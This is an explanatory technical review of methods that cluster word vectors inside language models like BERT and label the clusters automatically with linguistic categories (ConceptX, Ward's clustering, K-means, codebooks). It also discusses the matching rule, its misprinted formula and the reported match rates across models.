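# Labelling clusters in language models with linguistic categories: methods, findings and limits

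## What is being clustered, and what are the linguistic categories?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. Researchers can collect these lists for many thousands of words, sort them into groups with a clustering algorithm, and then ask what the members of each group have in common. Reading through the groups by hand is slow, so a faster method is to use categories that linguists have long sorted words into, such as "plural noun", "verb of motion" or "city name". If nearly all the words in a group belong to one category, researchers label the group with that category.

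Two papers by overlapping teams set up the method. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered words inside BERT, a Google model then in wide use, and compared the clusters with human judgements and existing linguistic labels. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) dropped the human annotators and compared clusters from seven models with linguistic labels automatically, a method they called ConceptX. All of these models are small and old by today's standards, but the terms and most of the category lists are still in use, and the results are hard to understand without them.

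### From a word to a vector

A word type is a distinct word form, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The students drink a red drink" has six tokens but only five word types, because "drink" occurs twice. In language modelling, "token" instead means one of the pieces into which software splits a text before the model processes it, and a rare word may be split into several pieces. To compare the model with a linguist's labels, researchers have to get from these pieces back to whole words. Dalvi and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, kept only the leftmost piece, reasoning that averaging might dilute the signal of the category.

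Linguists do not fully agree on where words end either. Abzianidze and Bos (2017), in *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging*, give the example "20-year-old man from New Zealand". Someone labelling parts of speech would count five tokens, while someone labelling meanings would count six, splitting up "20-year-old" and treating "New Zealand" as one unit.

The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, one on top of another. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out a new one of the same length, 768 numbers. One position in that list is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation. (Some authors use the word more narrowly: Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, reserve it for units in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block.) In symbols, for word *w* at layer *l* with *H* neurons,

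y^l(w) = ( y₁^l(w), y₂^l(w), …, y_H^l(w) ).

This list is the token's contextual vector, so called because its numbers depend on the rest of the sentence. BERT first looks up a stored vector for each word, so the two tokens of "drink" above start with the same vector, apart from a component that encodes position. From the first layer on, each token's vector also takes in information from the tokens around it. "Drink" after "students" and "drink" after "a red" therefore end up with different vectors, and a clustering algorithm may put them in different groups.

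Whether clustering separates a word's noun and verb uses depends on how far apart their vectors lie, which varies from word to word. In *Word class flexibility*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how similar the noun and verb senses of 138 frequent English words are, on a scale from 0 to 2, and compared the ratings with the distance between each word's average noun vector and average verb vector. In BERT, agreement with the human ratings improved up to about the fourth layer and then levelled off. When plotted, the noun and verb vectors overlap heavily for "work", which people rated 2, and hardly at all for "ring", which they rated 0. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, so they may hide some separation. "Drink" has closely related noun and verb senses, so it probably behaves more like "work".

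Many English words are used as both nouns and verbs. Li and colleagues found that about 25% of dictionary words used mainly as nouns are also used as verbs at least 5% of the time, and about 47% of those used mainly as verbs are also used as nouns.

### Tokens, neurons and latents

For a single layer, one can picture all the vectors as a table with a row for every token in the sample and a column for every neuron. Dalvi and colleagues had about 210,000 rows and 768 columns. Sorting the rows by similarity yields groups of tokens. These are the main object of study, and "cluster" without further qualification means a group of this kind. Both 2022 papers measure the distance between two tokens by taking the difference at each neuron, squaring it and adding up the results over all neurons:

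d(w, w′) = Σ_h ( y_h(w) − y_h(w′) )².

Grouping the columns instead would yield sets of neurons whose activations rise and fall together over the sample. Researchers more often assemble a group of neurons by searching for the smallest set from which they can predict some label. A group of neurons has no member words, so describing it requires checking which words activate it.

More recent work also studies the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activation vectors as combinations of a few active units out of many thousands. These units are called latents or, in much of the literature, features. Bondielli and colleagues examined an SAE with 131,072 latents for a layer of 4,096 neurons in Meta's Llama 3 8B. They looked for groups of latents that together respond to one part of speech, rather than for clusters of tokens.

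The literature blurs these distinctions. Dalvi and colleagues cluster tokens, although they write in their methods section that they cluster "the hidden nodes" of each layer, which would mean neurons. Their algorithm starts by giving each word its own cluster and then merges clusters. They report that it needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 input vectors, and that this grows with the square of the number of items. Each layer has only 768 neurons, so memory would not be a problem if they were clustering neurons.

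Because memory is limited, only some words are clustered. Dalvi and colleagues started with 250,000 sentences of news text, about five million tokens, and removed words that occur only once, very frequent words, and closed-class words such as "the", "of" and "and". This would remove "the" and "a" from the example sentence before clustering, so a category like "determiner" had almost no chance of appearing. Sajjad and colleagues kept about 25,000 word types with ten occurrences of each, so a large cluster can consist of just a few distinct words.

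### The category lists

Each resource below divides the vocabulary differently. The table shows how five tagsets and WordNet classify the words in the example sentence. The labels follow the published definitions, and the WordNet row gives only the most obvious entries.

| | The | students | drink | a | red | drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | DT | NNS | VBP | DT | JJ | NN |
| Universal Dependencies | DET | NOUN | VERB | DET | ADJ | NOUN |
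| Semantic tags | DEF | ROL | ENS | DIS | COL | CON |
| Chunk tags | B-NP | I-NP | B-VP | B-NP | I-NP | I-NP |
| CCG supertags | NP/N | N | (S\NP)/NP | NP/N | N/N | N |
| WordNet, as a word list | none | noun.person | noun.food, verb.consumption | none | adj.all | noun.food, verb.consumption |

The Penn Treebank is a hand-labelled corpus of English from the early 1990s. Its part-of-speech tagset has 36 tags for words and 12 more for punctuation and currency symbols. The tags distinguish inflected forms. For example, "students" is a plural noun (NNS), the second "drink" is a singular noun (NN), and verbs have six tags according to their form. Both 2022 papers use this tagset.

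Newer work tends to use the tags of Universal Dependencies, an international project that labels many languages under a single scheme. *Universal POS tags* lists 17 tags, which cover open classes such as NOUN and VERB, closed classes such as DET (determiner), and punctuation, symbols and anything else. Number and tense are annotated separately, so the plural "students" and the singular "drink" are both tagged NOUN. The set is mostly coarser than Penn's, but it has separate tags for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, which Penn combines under IN.

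Semantic tags classify a word by what it contributes to the meaning of its sentence. Abzianidze and Bos developed them for the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of English texts with Dutch, German and Italian translations, because part-of-speech tags did not give them enough information to build logical formulas. The Penn scheme tags both "no" and "every" as determiners, although they mean opposite things. Version 0.7 of the semantic tags has 73 tags in 13 groups. In the example, "students" is a role (ROL) and "drink" a concept (CON), whereas Universal Dependencies tags both as NOUN. Proper names have separate tags for persons, organisations, political entities such as Paris or Japan, and several other types. Unlike Penn tags, semantic tags do not mark plurals or separate adjectives from adverbs. A cluster of plural nouns could therefore match a Penn tag but no semantic tag, while a cluster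 of cities and countries could match a semantic tag more closely than a Penn tag.

The 2022 results may be based on a slightly older version of this list. When Sajjad and colleagues merge the tags into broader groups, they include a single tag for quantities, but Abzianidze and Bos had already split that tag into concrete and vague quantities for version 0.7.

Chunk tags and CCG supertags describe syntax. A chunk is a short phrase, and there are 11 types, including noun phrase (NP) and verb phrase (VP). Each tag combines a chunk type with B for the first word of the chunk or I for a later word, which gives 22 tags in the dataset that Sajjad and colleagues used. In the noun phrase "a drink", "a" is B-NP because it comes first, and "drink" is I-NP.

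Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) gives each word a formula, called a supertag, for how it combines with its neighbours. A forward slash means that the word combines with something on its right, and a backslash means something on its left. The verb "drink" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP because it takes a noun phrase on the right ("a red drink"), then one on the left ("the students"), to form a sentence, S. With 1,272 supertags, CCG is by far the finest of the category sets described here. For example, verbs that take an object have different supertags from verbs that don't.

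WordNet is a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms and arranges these in a hierarchy. The clustering studies use only its broadest level, the supersenses. WordNet's *lexnames* manual page lists 45 of them: 26 for nouns, 15 for verbs, 3 for adjectives and 1 for adverbs. Sajjad and colleagues list only 26 for nouns, 2 for adjectives and 1 for adverbs, but their list is incomplete, since the same paper shows a cluster labelled "verb.cognition". The noun "drink" belongs under noun.food, which covers foods and drinks, and the verb "drink" under verb.consumption. WordNet has no entries for articles and other function words.

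LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) comes from psychology. James Pennebaker and his colleagues compiled its lists of words by theme, which researchers mostly use to relate people's word choice to their age, gender, personality or health. The clustering papers use labels such as "affect", "social", "work", "space" and "bio". "Drink" fits best under "bio", and "students" perhaps under "work".

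Both papers also use categories that need no resource: shared prefixes and suffixes, shared strings of letters, capitalisation, and position as the first or last word of a sentence.

### Labels in context and labels from a list

For the Penn, semantic, chunk and CCG tags, the 2022 studies trained a classifier on hand-labelled sentences, then used it to tag every token of the news text in the context of its sentence. The two tokens of "drink" therefore correctly get different tags. Sajjad and colleagues report an accuracy of 95 to 97% on test sentences, so most labels are right. But the classifier is built on BERT, so its errors may well follow BERT's own way of grouping words.

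With WordNet and LIWC, Dalvi and colleagues looked words up in the lexicon directly. The lookup ignores the sentence, so each token of "drink" gets every label listed for that form, noun and verb senses alike. They could have chosen senses from context, since WordNet distinguishes them and software exists to pick the right one. Instead, they compared vectors that vary with the sentence against labels fixed for each word form. Sajjad and colleagues use this difference to explain why the word lists and the tagsets perform differently at different layers, and any comparison between WordNet and part-of-speech scores has to account for it.

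### Why cluster first and label afterwards

Before these papers, researchers usually looked for linguistic categories in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the model's activations. To find out whether a layer holds information about parts of speech, they collect contextual vectors for words with known tags, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the tag can be recovered from the vectors.

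Dalvi and colleagues' main objection to probing is that researchers must choose the labels in advance. Researchers can therefore find only the categories they thought to test, and their choice may reflect their assumptions about language more than anything in the model. Feldhus and Kopf repeat the objection in their survey three years later. The Penn tagset, for example, has a single tag for numbers, and a probe for that tag could score very well. But in BERT's last layer, Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster of decimal numbers that stood for percentages and another for sums of money. A probe for "number" would never have revealed this split, because it had no labels for the two groups.

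Clustering needs no labels, so it can reveal groupings that no one had in mind. But the distance between two tokens adds up differences over all the neurons, so a property that affects only a few neurons may have little influence on which tokens are grouped together. A probe could still detect that property easily. Failure to find a cluster for a category is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information, and Sajjad and colleagues accordingly present clustering and probing as complementary.

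Naming the clusters also reintroduces human choices, since a fixed list can supply only the names that are on it. But clustering first makes a bad list easier to notice, because it leaves groups that fit no label, which the researcher can then inspect. A researcher who probes for the wrong categories still gets a respectable score for each of them, so the scores don't reveal the problem.

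## How does a cluster get its label automatically?

Sajjad and colleagues wanted labels for every cluster in seven models. With 1,000 clusters in each of twelve layers, that came to about 84,000 clusters, far more than anyone could read. Their method, ConceptX, treats each layer separately and has five steps:

1. Sample 250,000 sentences of news text and keep a limited number of tokens.
2. Run the sentences through the model and collect a contextual vector for each token, averaging the pieces of split words.
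3. Merge the tokens into clusters until 1,000 are left.
4. Tag the same sentences automatically with each set of linguistic categories.
5. Give a cluster a category's label if at least 90% of its members carry that label.

Nobody reads the clusters, but people chose the sample, the number of clusters and the threshold, all of which affect the labels.

### Which tokens go in

The sample contains about five million tokens, too many to cluster because the algorithm stores the distance between every pair. For 200,000 tokens, that is about 20 billion distances, which fill 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Sajjad and colleagues report a total of 400 gigabytes, and working copies presumably account for the difference. The vectors take up less than one gigabyte. Memory grows with the square of the number of tokens, so clustering all five million would take about 250,000 gigabytes.

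One could also shorten the vectors with principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce the number of dimensions. Sajjad and colleagues decided against this because it might lose information. It also would not have saved much memory, since the number of distances depends on the number of tokens, not the length of their vectors.

They instead cut the number of tokens to about 250,000 by dropping word types with fewer than ten occurrences and keeping only ten tokens of each remaining type. A common word therefore has no more weight than one that occurs only ten times. The Penn tag for modal verbs (such as "can", "must" and "would") covers only about ten word types, so it contributes about 100 tokens.

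Dalvi and colleagues did nearly the opposite and clustered mostly rare words, because their cut-off for very frequent words was ten occurrences. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their own analysis on a similar sample, with words that occur two to ten times. The differences between layers stayed much the same, though the curves for WordNet and LIWC shifted slightly, which they attribute to the larger number of proper nouns among rare words.

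### Merging by Ward's criterion

Starting from single tokens, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that are cheapest to join, and Ward's criterion defines the cost. For any cluster, one can take the mean of its vectors and add up the squared distances of the members from that mean, which measures how spread out the cluster is. The cost of a merge is the amount by which it increases the total spread. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and means m_A and m_B, this works out as

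cost(A, B) = n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B) × ‖m_A − m_B‖².

Suppose a layer had only one neuron, and four tokens had these activations: "Paris" 1, "Rome" 2, "walked" 5 and "ran" 7.

- Joining "Paris" and "Rome" costs ½ × 1² = 0.5, less than any other pair, so the algorithm merges them. Their mean is 1.5.
- Joining "walked" and "ran" now costs ½ × 2² = 2, while adding "walked" to the two cities would cost ⅔ × 3.5² ≈ 8.2. The algorithm merges the verbs, whose mean is 6.
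- Joining the cities and the verbs would cost 1 × 4.5² = 20.25. If the researcher has asked for two clusters, the algorithm stops before this merge.

The penalty for merging two clusters also depends on their size. Merging two single tokens at a distance of 1 carries a penalty of 0.5, but merging two clusters of 100 tokens whose means are equally far apart carries a penalty of 50. The algorithm therefore tends to leave several medium-sized clusters instead of forming one huge one, and a common category like "singular noun" ends up spread over many clusters.

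Merges are final, so a token that joins the wrong cluster early stays there even if a better cluster forms later. But the sequence of merges also forms a tree that shows which clusters are most closely related. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT's clusters of percentages and sums of money are siblings in this tree, so further merging would have combined them into a single cluster of decimal numbers.

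### Why 1,000 clusters?

The researcher has to set the number of clusters, K, which determines when the algorithm stops. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing K, but neither gave a usable value.

The elbow method plots the total spread within clusters against the number of clusters, K. The spread always falls as K grows, and reaches zero when every token has its own cluster. If the data has a natural number of groups, the curve should drop steeply up to that number and then flatten out. Sajjad and colleagues found that the spread kept falling with no such bend, and following the curve led to many clusters with fewer than five words.

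The silhouette method checks how well each token fits its cluster. If *a* is the token's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 for a token that clearly belongs in its cluster, and negative for one that would fit better in another cluster. The average score was highest when the tokens were divided into ten clusters. These would have held about 25,000 tokens each, making them much too coarse to separate surnames from cities, for example.

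Such conflicting answers suggest that no single number is right and that the tokens form groups at many scales. Sajjad and colleagues therefore tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 as a compromise, though they admit it may not be the best value. Dalvi and colleagues also chose 1,000. Their rule of thumb was to avoid having many clusters with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five word types.

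To test how much this choice matters, Sajjad and colleagues repeated the analysis with 600 clusters and found largely the same trends from layer to layer. This is good evidence that the comparison between layers does not depend on K, but weaker evidence that the overall share of labelled clusters does not, because a larger K produces more small clusters, which pass the 90% threshold more easily. For example, a cluster that contains only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective".

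### How accurate are the tags?

The BERT-based taggers that label the news text are not equally accurate. Sajjad and colleagues report these figures for held-out test sentences:

| Category set | Tags | Training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn parts of speech | 48 | 36,557 | 96.7% |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 36,928 | 96.2% |
| Chunk tags | 22 | 8,881 | 96.9% |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 39,101 | 94.9% |

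Tagging errors make a cluster look less uniform than it is. Suppose the Penn tagger's errors are random and none of them wrongly assigns the cluster's main label. A cluster made up entirely of plural nouns would then appear to be 96.7% plural nouns and easily pass, but one that is really 92% plural nouns would appear to be 89% and fail. So about 93% of a cluster must really belong to one category for the cluster to match a Penn tag, and about 95% for it to match a CCG supertag.

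Taggers mostly confuse similar tags, such as the past tense and the past participle of "walked", so clusters of these words probably lose more matches than others. The test sentences come from the same corpora as the training sentences, so accuracy may be somewhat lower on the news text, which nobody labelled by hand.

### The matching rule and its misprint

The rule for accepting a label is simple to state. Let *c* be the members of a cluster and *z* all the words in the data that carry a certain label. The cluster matches the label if

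purity = |c ∩ z| / |c| ≥ θ,

where |c ∩ z| is the number of members that carry the label and the threshold θ is 0.9.

However, this is not the formula that Sajjad and colleagues printed. Theirs counts the words that the cluster and the category share, but then divides by *J*, which they define as the total number of words with that label. In the notation above, that is

coverage = |c ∩ z| / |z|.

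Purity and coverage can give very different results. Suppose a cluster of 200 words contains 190 of the 3,000 adjectives in the data. Its purity is 190/200, or 95%, so it matches "adjective". Its coverage is only 190/3,000, or about 6%, which is far too low to match under the printed formula.

Sajjad and colleagues did not correct the formula for the conference proceedings. In the main text, they write only that the cluster and the category must have "at least 90% match", which could mean either. But in the appendix they clearly describe purity, explaining that "good" and "great" match "adjective" because more than 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives.

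Other papers by the same group also use purity. Dalvi and colleagues require that 90% of a cluster's tokens carry the label. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, give a formula that divides by the size of the cluster. The instructions for the released ConceptX code, *Analyzing Latent Concept in Pre-trained Transformer Models*, name the script that computes the score and the files it needs, but give no formula. The instructions for the later paper's code, *Latent Concept Analysis* from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), describe the threshold only as the percentage at which a cluster and a category count as aligned.

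Sajjad and colleagues almost certainly computed purity rather than coverage, so the *J* in their formula should be *I*, their symbol for the size of the cluster. Each token belongs to exactly one cluster, so in any layer at most one cluster can contain 90% of a category's tokens. The Penn tagset has 48 tags, so under coverage at most 48 of 1,000 clusters, or less than 5%, could match one. Yet they report part-of-speech matches for at least 13% of clusters in every model. This limit is not strict, because the printed formula counts distinct words, which can occur in more than one cluster. But a cluster of a few hundred tokens cannot contain 90% of several thousand nouns by either count.

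A label based on purity describes most of the words in a cluster, but it does not show that the cluster contains most words of that kind. In the example, 190 of the cluster's 200 words are adjectives, but the other 2,810 of the 3,000 adjectives are in other clusters. The 190 may well share something more specific that sets them apart from the other adjectives, such as being about size, which the label does not capture.

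The rule also doesn't specify whether to count tokens or word types. Dalvi and colleagues count tokens, while the definitions in Sajjad and colleagues refer to sets of unique words. Suppose a cluster contains ten tokens of "running", all tagged as verbs, and one token each of the nouns "race" and "marathon". Verbs make up 10 of the 12 tokens (83%) but only 1 of the 3 word types. The two counts differ most for clusters dominated by a single word.

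Neither of the 2022 papers explains why it uses a 90% threshold. Hawasly and colleagues use 95%, which they say leaves a 5% margin for noise, and report that their patterns also hold at higher and lower values. How strict a threshold is depends on cluster size, since 90% allows 20 exceptions in a cluster of 200 words but none in a cluster of fewer than ten. Hawasly and colleagues also ignore clusters with five word types or fewer, which removes pairs like "good" and "great".

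### One cluster, eight sets of categories

An invented cluster of 20 tokens shows how the rule works in practice. It contains 19 names of countries and one adjective:

France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Turkey, Egypt, Kenya, Japan, China, India, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico, Canada, French.

Suppose three of the countries come directly before another noun, as in "Germany coach". Suppose also that seven of the 20 tokens, including "French", come after the first word of their noun phrase, as "Italy" does in "northern Italy". A 90% match requires at least 18 of the 20 tokens to share a label.

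| Category set | Most common label | Tokens | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn parts of speech | NNP (singular proper noun) | 19 | yes |
| Universal Dependencies | PROPN (proper noun) | 19 | yes |
| Semantic tags | GPE (geopolitical entity) | 19 | yes |
| WordNet | noun.location | 19 | yes |
| Capitalisation | title case | 20 | yes |
| CCG supertags | N | 16 | no |
| Chunk tags | B-NP | 13 | no |
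| Last letter | -a or -y | 4 each | no |

The cluster gets five labels, some more informative than others. "Singular proper noun" would fit a cluster of surnames just as well, while "geopolitical entity" is close to what a human reader would write. The labels also overlap. A country name is always a proper noun, and in English it always has a capital letter, so five matches are not five separate findings. Sajjad and colleagues count a cluster only once in their overall match rate, however many labels it has.

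CCG and chunk tags fail for a different reason. They describe a word's role in its sentence, and a country name can have several roles. These 20 tokens vary in syntactic role, but their vectors are close together because of what the words mean.

Replacing three more of the countries with "German", "Polish" and "Greek" lowers the most common Penn tag, semantic tag and WordNet label to 16 of 20 each, or 80%, and the cluster loses every label except title case. A human reader would still see at once that it is about countries. A similar mixture of lower-case words, such as "music", "law" and "medicine" with "musical" and "legal", would probably get no label.

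### K-means and larger samples

Agglomerative clustering is limited to about 250,000 tokens, but other algorithms avoid this limit. Hawasly and colleagues compared agglomerative clustering with two alternatives.

K-means begins with K points placed among the vectors. It assigns each token to the nearest point, moves each point to the mean of its tokens, and repeats both steps until the points stop moving. It compares tokens only with the K points, not with each other, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

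The Leaders algorithm shrinks the data before agglomerative clustering. It goes through the tokens once, and any token within a set distance of an earlier one joins that token's group. The clustering then runs on the group means. The result depends on the order of the tokens.

Nobody knows the correct clusters, so there is no direct way to tell which algorithm is best. Hawasly and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on a tagging task. Fine-tuning groups the vectors in the upper layers by tag, so a good algorithm should recover those tags. They scored each algorithm on the share of clusters that match some tag and the share of tags that at least one cluster matches, then averaged the two for an overall score. They call the second measure "coverage", but it does not measure how much of a category a single cluster contains.

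These results are for part-of-speech tags in BERT's last layer, with 600 clusters and a memory limit of 500 gigabytes. Memory and processor time are averages over the top three layers.

| Algorithm | Tokens | Memory | Time | Clusters that match a tag | Tags with a matching cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 450 GB | 13.8 hours | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 421 GB | 14.2 hours | 62.0% | 71.1% |
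| K-means | 906,000 | 13.6 GB | 9.0 hours | 68.3% | 75.5% |

These percentages are useful for comparing algorithms, but they are not match rates for ordinary BERT, because the model had just learned the tags it was tested on.

K-means also did better than agglomerative clustering on the same 245,000 tokens. There, 60.2% of its clusters matched a tag, so about 12 points of its lead come from the algorithm and another 8 from the extra data. Both algorithms found 60.0% of the tags on this smaller sample, so the improvement on that measure comes entirely from more data. Hawasly and colleagues link the advantage of K-means to its larger number of medium-sized clusters. Agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters and a few very large ones.

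K-means did not always do best. For CCG supertags, Leaders matched more clusters in two of the three layers tested, perhaps because supertags are themselves built up hierarchically. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, the two methods matched about the same number. K-means also produces no tree, so it cannot show that two clusters are siblings. Its result depends on its starting points, so Hawasly and colleagues ran it ten times with different ones.

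The lower memory requirement let them test how the frequency filters used in 2022 had affected the results. They clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, once with all the words and once without those that occur fewer than five or more than 1,000 times. The filter removed half of the data. The share of part-of-speech tags with a matching cluster fell from 56% to 29%, and the share of clusters with a match fell from 27.5% to 22.2%. They don't list which tags lost their match, but these probably include tags for function words, since words like "the" and "of" occur far more than 1,000 times in a large sample. The filters may therefore explain why some categories seemed to be missing from the 2022 models.

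### Learned codebooks

K-means and Ward's method group tokens one layer at a time, purely by distance. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead train a network to form groups that help predict a later layer.

Garg and colleagues' network contains a codebook of 400 vectors. It takes a token's vector from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of BERT, adjusts it slightly, and replaces it with a nearby vector from the codebook. A decoder then has to reconstruct the vectors at layer 12 from the resulting sequence. Tokens that share a codebook vector form a group, as tokens nearest to the same point do in K-means. Garg and colleagues use K-means to set the initial codebook, and during training each codebook vector follows the running average of the tokens assigned to it. Unlike in K-means, training also changes how the network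 adjusts the tokens' vectors, so tokens can move to another group if this helps with the reconstruction.

However, the decoder also receives the original lower-layer vectors, so it can reconstruct some of layer 12 without the codebook. Information that bypasses the codebook does not affect the groups.

Researchers who use a codebook still have to choose K. Garg and colleagues tried sizes from 50 to 1,200 and chose 400 by comparing results, but the network used the vectors so unevenly that only about 139 were effectively in use.

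Garg and colleagues report that people agreed more when shown groups from the codebook than when shown clusters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.864 against 0.59. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among annotators beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators were guessing the model's verdict on film reviews, not naming groups of words. Garg and colleagues took 19 sentences from reviews and found the word in each that most influenced the verdict. They then showed 14 people a word cloud of the group containing that word, without the sentence, and asked whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. The annotators were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with agglomerative clusters, while random guessing would give about 50%.

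This result shows that the codebook groups separate positive from negative words more cleanly, at least for these 19 sentences. Garg and colleagues did not test whether the groups also match parts of speech or WordNet categories any better. A group that mixes nouns, verbs and adjectives of praise would do very well in their study, but ConceptX would not label it.

Their closest equivalent to the matching rule is a purity score for sentiment, the share of a group's tokens that come from reviews of the same class. The score is 69% for the film reviews and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and they report it alongside the 50% that random assignment would give. The 2022 papers give no such baseline for their 90% threshold.

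### Combining automatic and human labels

Automatic labels can also give human annotators a starting point. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes an annotation platform with the same name as the method. It shows each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words larger, alongside the sentences the words come from and any label assigned by the matching rule. Annotators can search the web for unfamiliar words. The automatic labels save them from working out by hand that a cluster consists of past-tense verbs, for example, and leave more time for clusters that the rule could not label.

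The annotators judge whether the cluster represents a meaningful concept and whether it could form one together with a neighbouring cluster. For example, someone might combine a cluster of Hindu names with one of Muslim names. The second judgement relies on the tree that agglomerative clustering produces, so it would be hard to ask for with K-means clusters.

The project's main product is a set of human labels for clusters in BERT's last layer. Dalvi and colleagues picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters at random, and three annotators judged each one and then settled their disagreements. They found 243 of the clusters (87%) meaningful and thought that 142 of 187 could be combined with a sibling cluster. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 for whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 for whether it could be combined. These figures are more relevant to labelling than those from the codebook study, but they don't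 measure agreement on which label is right.

The annotators used 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic. A cluster can have several labels, and the labels form hierarchies. For example, ice hockey comes under sport, which comes under entertainment. None of the fixed lists has a category as specific as ice hockey.

Alam and colleagues report that the finished dataset has 997,195 labelled tokens. An average cluster has about 210 tokens, so 279 clusters would hold fewer than 60,000. The team presumably extended the labels to much more text after the annotation.

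An annotator who sees the automatic label "adjective" next to a cluster may accept it without looking for the narrower property that the words share. Alam and colleagues do not compare annotations made with and without the automatic labels, so it is unclear how strong this effect is.

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) extends the approach to programming languages by clustering token vectors from models trained on code. The clusters are labelled by combining syntactic categories from static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it, with descriptions from a prompted language model. Programming languages have an exact grammar, so software can determine each token's syntactic category by rule, which avoids most of the tagging errors that affect English text.

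## How many clusters match a linguistic category?

In the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues compared, between 44% and 72% of clusters matched at least one category. These totals include every kind of label, even those for words that merely share a few letters. Penn part-of-speech tags alone matched 13% to 26% of clusters, and chunk tags and CCG supertags matched even fewer.

Match rates vary with the layer, the sample of words and the granularity of the tags. They also change, sometimes drastically, when researchers train a model further on a specific task.

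### BERT's last layer

Dalvi and colleagues give a full breakdown for layer 12 of BERT. Of its 1,000 clusters, these numbers passed the 90% threshold:

| Category set | Matching clusters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Penn parts of speech | 297 | 30% |
| Casing | 229 | 23% |
| Semantic tags | 96 | 10% |
| CCG supertags | 87 | 8.7% |
| Chunk tags | 63 | 6.3% |
| WordNet | 39 | 3.9% |
| First word of a sentence | 35 | 3.5% |
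| Shared string of letters | 20 | 2.0% |
| LIWC | 15 | 1.5% |
| Suffix | 5 | 0.5% |

The counts overlap, so they don't add up to the share of clusters with at least one label. In their own data, Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that match a casing label consist of names. The table has 229 clusters that match a casing label, but 35 of these consist of sentence-initial words, which are capitalized for a different reason. If the same percentage applies to the rest, about 190 of them consist of names. Most of these presumably also match the proper-noun tag, so names could account for up to two-thirds of the part-of-speech matches. The 30% would then be weaker evidence that BERT groups verbs or adjectives by their grammatical form.

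A finer set of categories can match more clusters than a coarser one. More clusters match one of CCG's 1,272 supertags than one of the chunk scheme's 22 tags. Chunk tags depend on whether a word comes first in its phrase, which varies between sentences even for words of the same class.

### Seven models, averaged over layers

Sajjad and colleagues calculated a rate for each layer and averaged these rates. The "coarse" columns in this table are for merged tags, such as a single tag for all nouns.

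| Model | Any category | Any, coarse | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse | Semantic tag | Semantic tag, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% | 7% | 15% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% | 9% | 18% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% | 10% | 20% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% | 9% | 17% |
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% | 10% | 18% |
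| mBERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% | 16% | 26% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% | 11% | 21% |

Cased BERT, unlike uncased BERT, distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. ALBERT is a smaller variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. mBERT and XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa) are multilingual.

For the other category sets, Sajjad and colleagues give only ranges across the models. WordNet matches 11% to 21% of clusters, LIWC 5% to 16% and casing 7% to 11%. CCG supertags match at most 14% and chunk tags at most 7%.

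A higher match rate does not mean a better model. XLNet has the lowest total match rate of the seven models but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

### Why 30% in one study and 13% in the other?

Both 2022 papers report a part-of-speech rate for cased BERT, using the same tagset and 90% threshold. The most obvious difference is that the 30% is for the last layer alone, while the 13% is an average that includes the lower layers, where few clusters match a part of speech. For the word lists, the average is higher than the last-layer rate. WordNet matches 3.9% of clusters in BERT's last layer, but an average of at least 11% across the layers of each of the seven models.

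However, averaging probably does not explain the whole gap. Sajjad and colleagues report that mBERT's best layer reaches 38.9% for parts of speech, which is 13 points above its average. They say this is 18% higher than uncased BERT's figure. If they mean percentage points, uncased BERT's best layer reaches about 21%, which is 5 points above its average. If cased BERT's best layer is also 5 to 13 points above its average, it reaches 18% to 26%, which is still below 30%.

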